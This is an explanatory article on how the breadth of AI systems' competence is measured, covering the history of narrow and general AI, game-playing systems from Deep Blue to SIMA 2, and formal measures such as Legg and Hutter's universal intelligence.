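# The spectrum from narrow to general AI: how the breadth of a system's competence is measured

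## What "narrow" and "general" mean, and what the word "spectrum" claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A narrow AI, such as a chess program, is competent in one or a few domains. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is competent at most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do, although definitions differ on which tasks count and how well it must do them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT fit neither description well, which is one reason many writers now treat the range from narrow to general as a spectrum.

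Placing a system on that range requires four terms. A task is one thing that someone can ask a system to do and then score, such as winning a game or answering a question. A domain is a group of related tasks, such as board games or translation, and people choose where to draw the boundaries between domains. Performance is how well a system does on a given task. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks it can do to a stated standard.

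Performance and breadth need separate words because a system can be very good at one task and capable of little else. A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it does almost nothing besides arithmetic. A chess engine beats every human player but cannot translate a sentence. A chatbot can translate the sentence, explain a tax rule, write a short program and play some chess, so it is the broadest of the three, even though the engine will beat it at chess.

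How broad a system's competence appears depends on the stated standard. A good chatbot's range includes chess if the standard is playing legal moves, but probably not if it is beating a grandmaster. The usual standard is "human level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that this is no standard at all, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and because human competence itself depends on which tasks one picks. The paper concludes that the comparison is merely sociological. That goes a bit far, because a comparison with people is usable when it is spelled out, as in "better than half of the qualified translators in this sample".

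ChatGPT is hard to classify as simply narrow or general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs a single function at human level or better, and reports that most experts still put ChatGPT in that class. But the same passage cites test results that show competence in more than one function. On a framework covering ten cognitive domains, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with strong results in reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, and poor ones in long-term memory storage and speed.

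### Where the contrast came from

The ambition to build one program for everything is older than the terms "narrow AI" and "general AI". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed their General Problem Solver in 1957 and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). The textbook chapter *GPS* describes the aim as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. The program treated a problem as turning one expression into another by a set of allowed rules, much as a student rearranges an equation.

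The General Problem Solver did not turn out to be general. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, gave two reasons in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 1987). Most problems do not take the form of transforming one expression into another, and most of the knowledge that people use to solve them cannot be reduced to rules for doing so. McCarthy had chosen generality as the subject of his 1971 Turing Award lecture, but he could not get his thoughts into a form that satisfied him, so the text dates from 1986. By then, he wrote, the lack of generality in AI had been obvious for almost thirty years. One symptom was that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, beginning with the data structures. He wanted a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could draw on, but nobody knew how to build one.

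The programs that did work were specialised. MYCIN, a medical program, had many rules for inferring from symptoms and laboratory results which bacterium was making a patient ill. But as McCarthy pointed out, it could not represent the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. Engineers also sold "shells", which kept the reasoning machinery of such a program and let the buyer put in rules for another field. The machinery was therefore fairly general, though each finished product was narrow. In an older and more extreme case, Richard Friedberg represented behaviour as an arbitrary computer program and let the system improve by random changes to it. This representation was as general as possible, but the system learned only to move a single bit from one memory cell to another.

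Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on systems with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel adds that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology. Gubrud's definition, reproduced in a Stack Exchange post, covers systems that could replace human brains in work from running a mine to planning a battle, and it explicitly does not require them to be conscious.

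"Narrow AI" was already in use by then. According to Goertzel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it as the opposite of "strong AI" because the natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too disparaging for systems like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess very well.

### Weak and strong AI are a different matter

Kurzweil's pairing mixed two contrasts, and people still mix them. The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" AI in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to separate two claims about minds. Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program is a mind and literally understands things.

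Searle attacked the second view with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rule book to match Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that his written answers look like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle argued that a computer running the same rules understands none either. He accepted that people's understanding comes in degrees, since his own French was worse than his English and his German was worse still. But he said the computer's understanding was "zero", the same as an adding machine's.

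In Searle's argument, the answers are already as good as they could be, and the dispute is about what lies behind them. A test of breadth measures only the answers, so no result on such a test could prove him right or wrong. The two contrasts are also separate in practice. Searle's main target was a very narrow system, a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a customer who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Its defenders still made the strong claim, that it literally understood the stories.

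*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) still mixes breadth with consciousness. It equates domain-specific systems with weak AI and general systems with strong AI, which it says has consciousness, emotions and abstract thought. Under those definitions, we would have to decide whether a machine can feel before we could say whether a chatbot has a wider range than a chess engine. That seems unreasonable, because comparing their ranges is fairly easy.

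### Three claims inside one word

People who call the range a spectrum usually mean at least the first of these claims, and often slide into the others:

1. Breadth comes in degrees, so that one system can be more general than another without being fully general.
2. No sharp natural boundary divides the range into a narrow part and a general part.
3. A single line is enough to put systems in order of breadth.

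The first claim can be true even if either of the others is false. Water warms gradually along a single scale but still boils at a definite point, so something can vary by degree along a single line and still have a sharp boundary. AI systems could behave similarly if some capacity for learning new subjects appeared suddenly once a system's other abilities had developed far enough.

The third claim can fail on its own. Suppose system A wins at chess, checkers and Go, while system B translates and does arithmetic. Let S(A) and S(B) be the sets of tasks that each system does to the required standard. If S(A) contained everything in S(B) and more, A would be the broader system, but here neither set contains the other. A does more tasks (three to two), but B covers more domains (two to one). Placing both systems on one line requires giving each task a weight and adding up the weights of the tasks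 each system can do. That always produces an order or a tie, but a different set of weights may reverse the order.

The first claim is easy to support. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much writing on AI risk, describes large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, as having a fairly large degree of generality because text is a large domain, though less than a person has. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that generality "admits of degrees". It gives three examples: the chess computer Deep Blue could not even play checkers, the algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo could also master chess, and neither could fetch milk from a shop. The page also acknowledges that there is no mature formal theory of generality yet. A more general system copes with a wider range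 of environments, but nobody has an agreed way of counting environments. This matters for the third claim because, without a way of counting, we can distinguish systems that differ greatly in generality but cannot place all systems on a single line.

Not everyone accepts even the first claim in practice. *Levels of AGI*, the 2023 classification by Morris and colleagues, sorts breadth into two classes, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this as binary and proposed five degrees instead, the highest for a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. Five classes are more informative than two, but they do not show whether there is a real break somewhere between the second and the fourth.

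*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) makes a stronger statement. It calls general intelligence "a continuous spectrum" and says that a system's place on it depends on how varied the test tasks are, how far those tasks lie from the system's training, and how efficiently the system turns prior knowledge and training into performance. The paper combines these factors into one number, the g-index. In the formula, a task's distance from the training material, Ω, runs from 0 (the task was in the training set) to 1 and enters as e^(10Ω) under a square root.

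That choice has a large effect. For a system trained on a single domain, with performance held constant, a task at distance 0.9 adds about 55 times as much to the total as a task at distance 0.1. If the constant were 5 instead of 10, it would add about 7 times as much. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say they set such constants based on trends they saw while experimenting. This is a sensible way to build an index, but it gives little reason to believe that the same line exists in nature.

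The index also cannot test the second claim. Its smooth formula produces smoothly varying scores from any inputs, so a continuous scale is partly built in. The experiments add little evidence because the four language models were tested on tasks at an average distance of 0.09 from their training, which leaves the far end of the range unexamined. The paper also divides the spectrum into four levels, which it describes as approximate and subject to change.

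### What a system can do now, and what it can learn to do

The word "general" is also ambiguous in a way that goes back to the field's founders. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) presents two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, covers machines that perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The other, José Hernández-Orallo's paraphrase of McCarthy, covers machines that do tasks they have never seen and that nobody prepared them for. Minsky's definition concerns what a system can already do, while McCarthy's concerns its ability to learn, or at least to cope with the unfamiliar. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other.

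The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises judging a system's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows, and illustrates this with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her usual errands, so a test made up of those errands would favour her. But Beth would be faster to an address neither has visited.

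Chollet has a more pointed reason for the same preference. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that would serve for many other things. Chess skill is therefore decent evidence of broad ability in a person, but in a machine it may show only that the programmers were clever or that the machine had an enormous amount of practice. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill at a chosen task as they like. They can do this for a hundred tasks as well as for one, so a long list of competences does not prove that the system can learn another.

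Present competence is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. Chollet himself accepts task performance as the right measure when doing the specified task is all anyone wants from the system. A hospital that wants discharge letters in six languages needs to know whether the system can write them, and how it gained that ability matters less. But forecasting what the same system might do next year, in work nobody has thought of yet, requires measuring its learning ability.

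Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, applies the distinction to current models. He grants that they cover a huge range of tasks but argues that they don't adapt to new ones unaided, because a person still chooses the prompt, the settings for any further training and the documents to retrieve. The monograph is self-published and supports its argument with description rather than measurements. Its test is also too strict, since a new employee who needs a briefing would fail it. The distinction is still useful, and breadth as defined above belongs to coverage, because it describes what a system can do today. Measuring how well the system learns requires a separate test, with tasks that are new to the system and that its developers did not anticipate.

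An assessment goes roughly like this. The assessor decides what is under test, for example a bare model, a model with tools, or a learning method that could produce many programs. They choose the tasks, group them into domains, weight them and set the standard for success. They run the system and record its performance on each task and the task's difficulty. They also test it on tasks that nobody prepared it for. Finally, they report a single score or a separate score for each domain, and draw a line between "narrow" and "general" only if some rule or decision requires one.

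## Deciding what to assess: from chess engines to general game-playing programs

Before choosing tasks, an assessor has to decide what to assess. One option is a trained program, with everything it has learned held fixed. Another is the learning method that produced the program, which engineers can run again to make a different program for a different task. A third is the whole system, which consists of the program and its harness, the software that feeds it the task, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The same research can look narrow or fairly broad depending on this choice.

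AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, can be assessed as a method or as the programs that the method produces. The method learns a board game by playing against itself. M denotes the method, M(g) denotes the program it produces after training on game g and, as before, S(P) denotes the set of tasks that a program P can do. If the standard is playing at least as well as the best human players, S(M(chess)) contains only chess, so the chess program is as narrow as any other chess engine. The breadth of the method is the set of all games g for which M(g) meets the standard, and that set contains at least chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Both answers are correct, but "AlphaZero plays three games" is true only of the method, because no single network that DeepMind trained plays all three.

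Games suit this sort of comparison because their rules are exact and winning is easy to score. It is also fairly easy to find out what the engineers kept the same between games, what they retrained, and what information they gave the program in advance.

### One method, many trained programs

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its engineers wrote the rules for judging a position largely by hand and built special chips to search through chess moves. It had no learning method that could be rerun on checkers, so Deep Blue is narrow whichever unit the assessor picks. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, group it with other early breakthroughs on a single, very specialised task, and point out that such a success does not show how a system would do on the next task.

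DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning procedure, the same general network design and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind supplied the rules of each game and trained a separate network for each, starting from random play. The chess network cannot take a 19-by-19 Go board as input, so it cannot play Go.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, calls it surprising that one design could handle chess, shogi and Go. Chess has about 10^47 possible positions and shogi about 10^71, and nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for Go. Programs built for a single game had worked well until then, and the book credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. This is a fair description of the method, but the sample of games is small, and all three have two players who take turns and can see the whole board.

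AlphaZero seems to have lost little strength by being more general. According to *Learning to Play*, it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go-only system, without exploiting the fact that rotated or reflected Go positions are equivalent. It also searched far fewer chess positions per second than Stockfish, the conventional engine it played against. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 80,000 for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

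AlphaZero needs the rules because it plans by working out what the board would look like after each possible move. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, plans without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero keeps AlphaZero's search but runs it inside a model that it has learned. The program turns what it observes, such as an image of the board, into an internal state, which it uses to predict which moves are promising and what will follow from them. The internal state doesn't have to resemble the real board as long as it leads to good plans.

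MuZero stayed at a superhuman level in the three board games and set new records on 57 video games for the Atari 2600 console. In the board games it still received a list of the legal moves in the current position, so "without the rules" is a slight overstatement. DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game.

This sequence also shows that methods are hard to judge, because nobody has agreed when a changed method becomes a new one. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* credits AlphaGo's algorithms with playing chess as well as Go, and adds that "the same algorithm" excelled at Atari games. But the original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, AlphaZero did without them, and the Atari results came only after MuZero added a learned model. Counting all three as one method gives the method credit for two rounds of work that DeepMind's researchers did.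 A stricter assessor would freeze the code and settings, then count the games that version can learn.

### Atari games, and one network for many tasks

The Atari games come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that Marc Bellemare and colleagues built from games of the 1970s and 1980s. A program receives the screen as 210 by 160 colour pixels, 60 times a second. Raw scores are hard to compare across games, since 10,000 may be poor in one and 50 good in another. Researchers therefore usually rescale the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is the level of a human player, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe.

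Some researchers have also given their programs a copy of the game in which to try out moves before making them. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo left those results out of their comparison because a person at the console has only the screen. A program that can try out moves this way is part of a different system from one that can't, even if both use the same learning method.

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN (2015), learned 49 of the games from the pixels and the score. It used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. DQN reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49. For years, programs failed to match human play on some of the others. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo collected results for about 40 techniques and found seven games, including Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge, in which none had matched human play.

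In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. The same method worked across the whole benchmark, but each network it produced still played only one game. Saying that a program had mastered Atari would therefore be misleading if it suggested that one trained network could play both Pong and Pac-Man.

Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, is a single network that can play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every task, so no one has to retrain it to switch from a video game to a caption. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, largely by having it imitate recordings of specialist programs. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them, though that is a low standard.

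As a trained program, Gato is much broader than any of AlphaZero's networks. But AlphaZero's training method is broader when the aim is to master a new game because, unlike Gato's, it does not need an expert to copy.

DeepMind could arguably have had a multi-game program years earlier by combining the three AlphaZero networks with a line of code that selects the right one for each game. The result would be a single fixed program that plays all three games at full strength. It counts as broad under the definition used so far, and probably should, since it serves anyone who wants those three games. But it would be no better prepared for a fourth game than the separate networks were. Gato might be better prepared for a new task if something it learned in one task carries over to others, but its scores on the 604 training tasks don't show whether this happens.

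### General game playing: the rules arrive at the start

In all the cases above, engineers did part of the work for each new game, even if it was only coding the rules and starting the training. The computer scientist Michael Genesereth wanted a test that excluded this work. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, he asked whether the intelligence is in the program that follows a recipe or in the programmer who invented it. His group at Stanford organises the International General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005. Entrants submit finished programs, which receive the rules of a game only when the match begins.

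This requires a way of writing rules that a program can read. The organisers use the Game Description Language, which treats a position as a small database of facts. In tic-tac-toe, one fact might be that the cell in row 1, column 1 holds an X, and another that white has the move. Logical rules then define everything else:

- which roles there are, and which facts hold at the start;
- which moves are legal, given the current facts (a player may mark a cell if it is blank and the player has the move);
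- which facts hold after each move;
- when the game ends, and how many points from 0 to 100 each player then gets (a full tic-tac-toe board with no line is worth 50 to both).

Such a description takes under 50 lines for tic-tac-toe and several hundred for chess or checkers, according to *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013). The language covers games with a finite number of positions, players and moves. All players move at every step, so a player waiting for a turn makes a move that does nothing.

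A match begins when a central program, the game manager, sends each player its role, the full description of the game and two time limits. The start clock limits the time for studying the rules, and the play clock limits the time for each move. IEEE Spectrum reported limits of 5 or 10 minutes for the start clock and one minute for the play clock. The manager then collects the moves and works out the new position, turn after turn, until the game is over. In the first competition the players were not told the name of the game, so a program that had encountered chess before would have had to recognise it from the rules.

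The competition's organisers prefer games that nobody has prepared for. Genesereth and Björnsson's examples include checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The preliminary round includes single-player puzzles and multiplayer games, and the best eight programs advance to a knockout stage of two-player games. The competition typically draws 10 to 15 entries a year.

The first entries relied on rules of thumb that suit many games, such as keeping plenty of moves available and leaving the opponent few. The 2005 winner, Cluneplayer, spent the start clock playing practice games to decide how to weight each rule. This went badly wrong in the 2006 final, which was a kind of checkers with compulsory captures. Cluneplayer had put a heavy weight on restricting the opponent's moves, and the best way it could find to do that was to give away its own pieces, often with no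 chance of taking any in return.

The big improvement was Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays many partly random games to the end and averages the results, trying moves that look good so far more often. The method needs only the rules, so it works on games the programmer has never heard of. CadiaPlayer won the competition with it in 2007, 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every entry used some version.

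Later programs made better use of the start clock by analysing the rules. Suppose a game consists of two unrelated games played side by side, with ten moves available in each. A program that misses this has to consider 100 combinations at every step, while one that notices it can search the two games separately. Genesereth and Björnsson knew of published algorithms for finding such structure, but as of 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the competition. Two years later, IEEE Spectrum described a new generation of winners that concentrated on processing the rules before play.

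These programs became good players. A human won the first exhibition match against the winning program, but programs won all the later matches that Genesereth and Björnsson record. They were still no match for specialised programs at Go or poker, and IEEE Spectrum did not expect them to catch up. AlphaZero later reached top strength with a general method, but it trained for hours or days on thousands of specialised chips, while a general game player has ten minutes.

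The distinction between program and method largely disappears here. The program is fixed when its authors submit it, and it has to work out how to play each new game. This seems to me a better way to find out how much a system can do without its engineers than judging a method like AlphaZero, because nobody can quietly help the program between games.

The range of games is limited because the programs get complete rules and nothing is hidden. Genesereth and Björnsson describe harder versions. One has hidden information, as in Battleship. In another, the program is given examples of play and has to infer the rules. In the hardest, it gets only sensors, a way to act and a meter showing how well it is doing. An Atari program is in much the same position with its pixels, joystick and score, except that it trains for a long time on each game.

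### GVGAI: unseen games and a simulator

The General Video Game AI competition (GVGAI) extended the idea to arcade games in 2014. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) traces the motive to an earlier car-racing contest. Over five years, the entries got faster but also included more and more engineering that was useful only for that game. The GVGAI organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the test games secret.

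A short text file defines each game's objects, what happens when two of them collide, and how the game ends. By 2020 there were more than 180 games, according to *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (2020). Entrants can practise on public sets, but the final ranking comes from ten games they have not seen, with five levels each. The best program in each game gets 25 points, the next gets 18, and so on down to 1 point for tenth place. The program with the most points across the ten games wins.

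Unlike Genesereth's players, these programs never receive the rules. They get an abstract description of the game state, with the score, the player's health and possessions, and the position and general type of every object, so they don't have to interpret pixels. In the planning contests they also get a simulator, called the forward model, that lets them copy the current state, try an action and get a possible result. They have 40 milliseconds for each move, and a program that takes more than 50 is disqualified.

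Entrants had submitted more than 200 programs to the planning contests by the time *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* appeared in 2018. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that even the best programs rarely won more than about half of their games in the competition sets. When one researcher gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times its usual computing time, its results improved only slightly, mostly because it lost less often.

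Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo note that different programs did best in different games. Most of the improvements that Perez-Liebana and colleagues survey also worked better in some games than in others. For example, making a program repeat each action several times lowered its average result across one set of games, but in a few of those games the program lost every attempt without the repetition.

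The most successful entry, YOLOBOT, took advantage of this. It won four of the single-player contests by combining two search methods. If a game appeared to have no random element, YOLOBOT looked for an exact winning sequence of moves, and otherwise it used Monte Carlo tree search. This resembles the box with three AlphaZero networks, but YOLOBOT's switch depends on a property that every game either has or lacks, so it is useful in games its developers never saw.

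YOLOBOT also depended heavily on the simulator. In 2017, GVGAI added a learning contest in which programs have no simulator and must learn by playing. An adapted YOLOBOT did poorly there, which its developers attributed to the substitute they had written for predicting collisions. In another experiment, Perez-Liebana and colleagues tested earlier winners under altered conditions, such as an inaccurate simulator or moves that sometimes failed. The simple sample programs rose to the top of the ranking, and YOLOBOT did very badly. A GVGAI win rate therefore measures a program together with its simulator, and it may not hold if either changes.

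### Game agents built on language models

Recent game agents are often built from a language model, which gives them a good deal of knowledge about the world before they play anything. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) built one from Gemini Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Google's Gemini model. The team trained it on recordings of people playing, then by trial and error on tasks whose outcome could be checked automatically. The training covered ten 3D environments: three research simulations and seven commercial games, such as Valheim and No Man's Sky. The agent takes the screen image and instructions in ordinary language as input, and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It uses the same weights in all ten environments.

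SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in these environments and came close to experienced human players, although it was weaker in combat and in gathering resources. The team then tested it on games excluded from its gameplay training. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 succeeded at 2 of 50 types of task and SIMA 2 at 26, though this count does not measure how reliably it did each one. Minecraft was also not entirely new to SIMA 2, since the internet is full of material about the game. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in 2024, is a better test of performance on an unfamiliar game, and SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 there too.

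The human comparison in these two games shows how awkward it is to test a fixed program against a person. The SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played either of these. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The team used first attempts because people learned so quickly that they were no longer beginners after two or three tasks. This is a reasonable way to measure what someone can do on arrival, but it leaves out the ability to learn quickly, which is most of what people are good at in a new game.

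The SIMA Team also tested ordinary Gemini models, without the game training, on the ten training environments. Even after considerable work on the prompts, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. So a model that can discuss a game at length may be almost unable to play it through a keyboard and mouse. These results are for 2025 models with one interface, and newer models or a different harness could do better. Other projects from that year, in which language models played through whole Game Boy games, are hard to compare with this one, partly because some harnesses gave the model internal game information as well as the screen image.

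The game training left the agent scoring 8.4% lower than the original Flash-Lite on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on graduate-level science questions. The team calls these losses minor. The science loss, at least, is not obviously minor for an assessment of breadth, because a drop that large could take the agent below the required standard in one domain while it reaches the standard in another.

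What counts as SIMA 2 also depends on which components the assessor includes. In one set-up, the larger Gemini Pro watches the game and gives SIMA 2 instructions, and together they built a campfire by following a diagram. In another, SIMA 2 learns a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another rates the attempts from 0 to 100, and the team retrains SIMA 2 on the rated attempts. On a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, the agent eventually scored above 50, the threshold for success, on every task. These ratings came from Gemini, so they are weaker evidence than the Minecraft results, which the game's own data confirmed. The retrained agent is also a different program from the one that first played ASKA, so the improvement should be credited to the training method.

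As with present competence and learning ability, the choice depends on what the result is for. A buyer should test the system that will run, including its harness, while a forecaster should test the method. The table gives the details needed in either case, and AlphaZero appears in it twice.

| What is under test | Games or tasks | Retraining for each game | Information given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, the program | 1 | No learning method to rerun | Rules and chess knowledge, built in largely by hand |
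| AlphaZero, one trained network | 1 | None within its own game | Rules |
| AlphaZero, the method | 3 board games | Yes, from scratch | Rules |
| MuZero, the method | 3 board games and 57 Atari games | Yes, from scratch | Board or screen, results, and legal moves in the current board position |
| DQN, the method | 49 Atari games | Yes, from scratch | Screen and score |
| Agent57, the method | 57 Atari games | Yes, from scratch | Screen and score |
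| Gato, one trained network | 604 tasks, including Atari games | None for those tasks | Mostly recordings of specialist programs doing the tasks |
| CadiaPlayer, the program | New games at each competition | None, only minutes of preparation | Complete rules at the start of the match |
| YOLOBOT with its simulator | 10 unseen games per contest | None | Abstract game state and simulator, but no rules |
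| SIMA 2, one trained model | 10 training environments, plus Minecraft and ASKA as scored tests | None | Screen and instructions, after training on human play in the 10 environments |

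## Choosing and weighting the tasks

Once the assessor knows what is under test, they have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts before they can assign a value to breadth. Suppose system A plays board games perfectly and can do nothing else, while system B is mediocre at everything. The assessor scores each system from 0 to 1 in every domain and takes the average.

| System | Board games | Translation | Coding | Vision | Average with board games as one domain | Average with board games as five domains |
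|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B leads by 0.30 to 0.25 when board games are a single domain. But the assessor is free to count five variants separately, such as chess, checkers, Go, shogi and backgammon. A then has full marks in five of eight domains and leads by 0.625 to 0.30, although neither system has changed. Two variants would be enough to put A ahead, since its average would be 2/5, or 0.40. Someone who preferred B could instead split translation into a hundred language pairs, and A's average would fall to about 0.01.

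Because B's scores are all equal, its average is 0.30 under any weights. A's average equals the share of the total weight given to board games. So A leads if board games deserve more than 30% of the weight, and we can't determine from test results whether they do.

One remedy is to fix the weight of each domain before dividing it among the tasks. If board games get a quarter of the total however many there are, each of the five variants gets a twentieth, and A's score goes back to 0.25. This is good practice because otherwise the area with the most test sets dominates the score. Someone still has to decide what counts as a domain, such as whether board games and coding are separate.

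Counting domains instead of averaging scores doesn't help much either, because the result depends on the score required to count a domain as covered. If the required score is 0.25, B covers four domains and A covers one. If it is 0.5, B covers none and A still covers one.

### Counting every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. They started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that picks actions, such as a program or a person pressing keys, and the environment is whatever the agent has to deal with. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

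In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can do better. With some imagination, nearly any test can be described in terms of actions, observations and rewards.

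Legg and Hutter then define an agent's universal intelligence as a weighted sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, and μ is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ. It is an expected value because the agent and the environment may both behave partly at random.
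- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, written for a chosen computer called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts about a million times as much as one with a 30-bit description. The weights must be unequal because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is preferable. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that looks for simple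 patterns first does better on average when simple environments have more weight.

Here, an environment's simplicity depends on the length of its description, not on how easy it is for an agent. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does. No environment could be easier, but it gets little weight because its description is long.

The formula ranks clear cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because chess has a fairly long description and the machine gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of which actions have paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one. That learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple regularities almost anywhere. The measure also needs no boundaries between domains, since it weights each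 environment by that environment's own description.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To establish K(μ), someone would have to find a program that describes the environment μ and show that no shorter one describes it. That requires checking what every shorter program does, but some run forever, and no general procedure can always tell which ones. Any known program for μ puts an upper limit on K(μ), but a shorter one may exist.

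### An approximate version that runs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a way to avoid calculating K. If a computer writes a program by choosing each bit at random, it produces any particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L). Short programs therefore appear more often, in roughly the proportions that the formula requires. The tester can sample programs this way, treat each as an environment, and take an unweighted average of the agent's rewards.

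Legg and Veness used an extended version of BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine. On each turn, the test puts the agent's action on an input tape, runs the program, and reads a reward and an observation from the output tape. It discards programs that never read or write anything and those that take more than 1,000 steps on a turn. A random bit determines whether an environment's rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

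They compared six agents, testing all but the slowest on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they had expected. The random agent was last, followed by one that tracks the average reward of each action, then three versions of a standard trial-and-error learning method. MC-AIXI, which plans ahead using a model of the environment that it builds as it goes, came first. It did less well in shorter trials, apparently because its model takes a long time to learn.

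This shows that the formula can be turned into a working test, but the fact that the agents ranked as expected is weak evidence that the test measures breadth. All six agents were small learning programs. Legg and Veness also looked at some of the environments and found those with the shortest programs dull, while many with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. A high score means that an agent copes with arbitrary symbol puzzles, but we can't infer from it whether the agent could also learn to translate.

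They acknowledged that the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. A language built around lists would give short descriptions, and so large weights, to environments that involve lists, while one built around logical rules would favour logic puzzles. A more elaborate machine might include three-dimensional space and some elementary physics. This is a form of the same problem as with the board games, because whoever chooses the language also chooses which environments count most.

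### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter had played this problem down. A program can translate between any two reference machines, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the translator. But the weight depends exponentially on K, so a translator of only 20 bits could raise or lower an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

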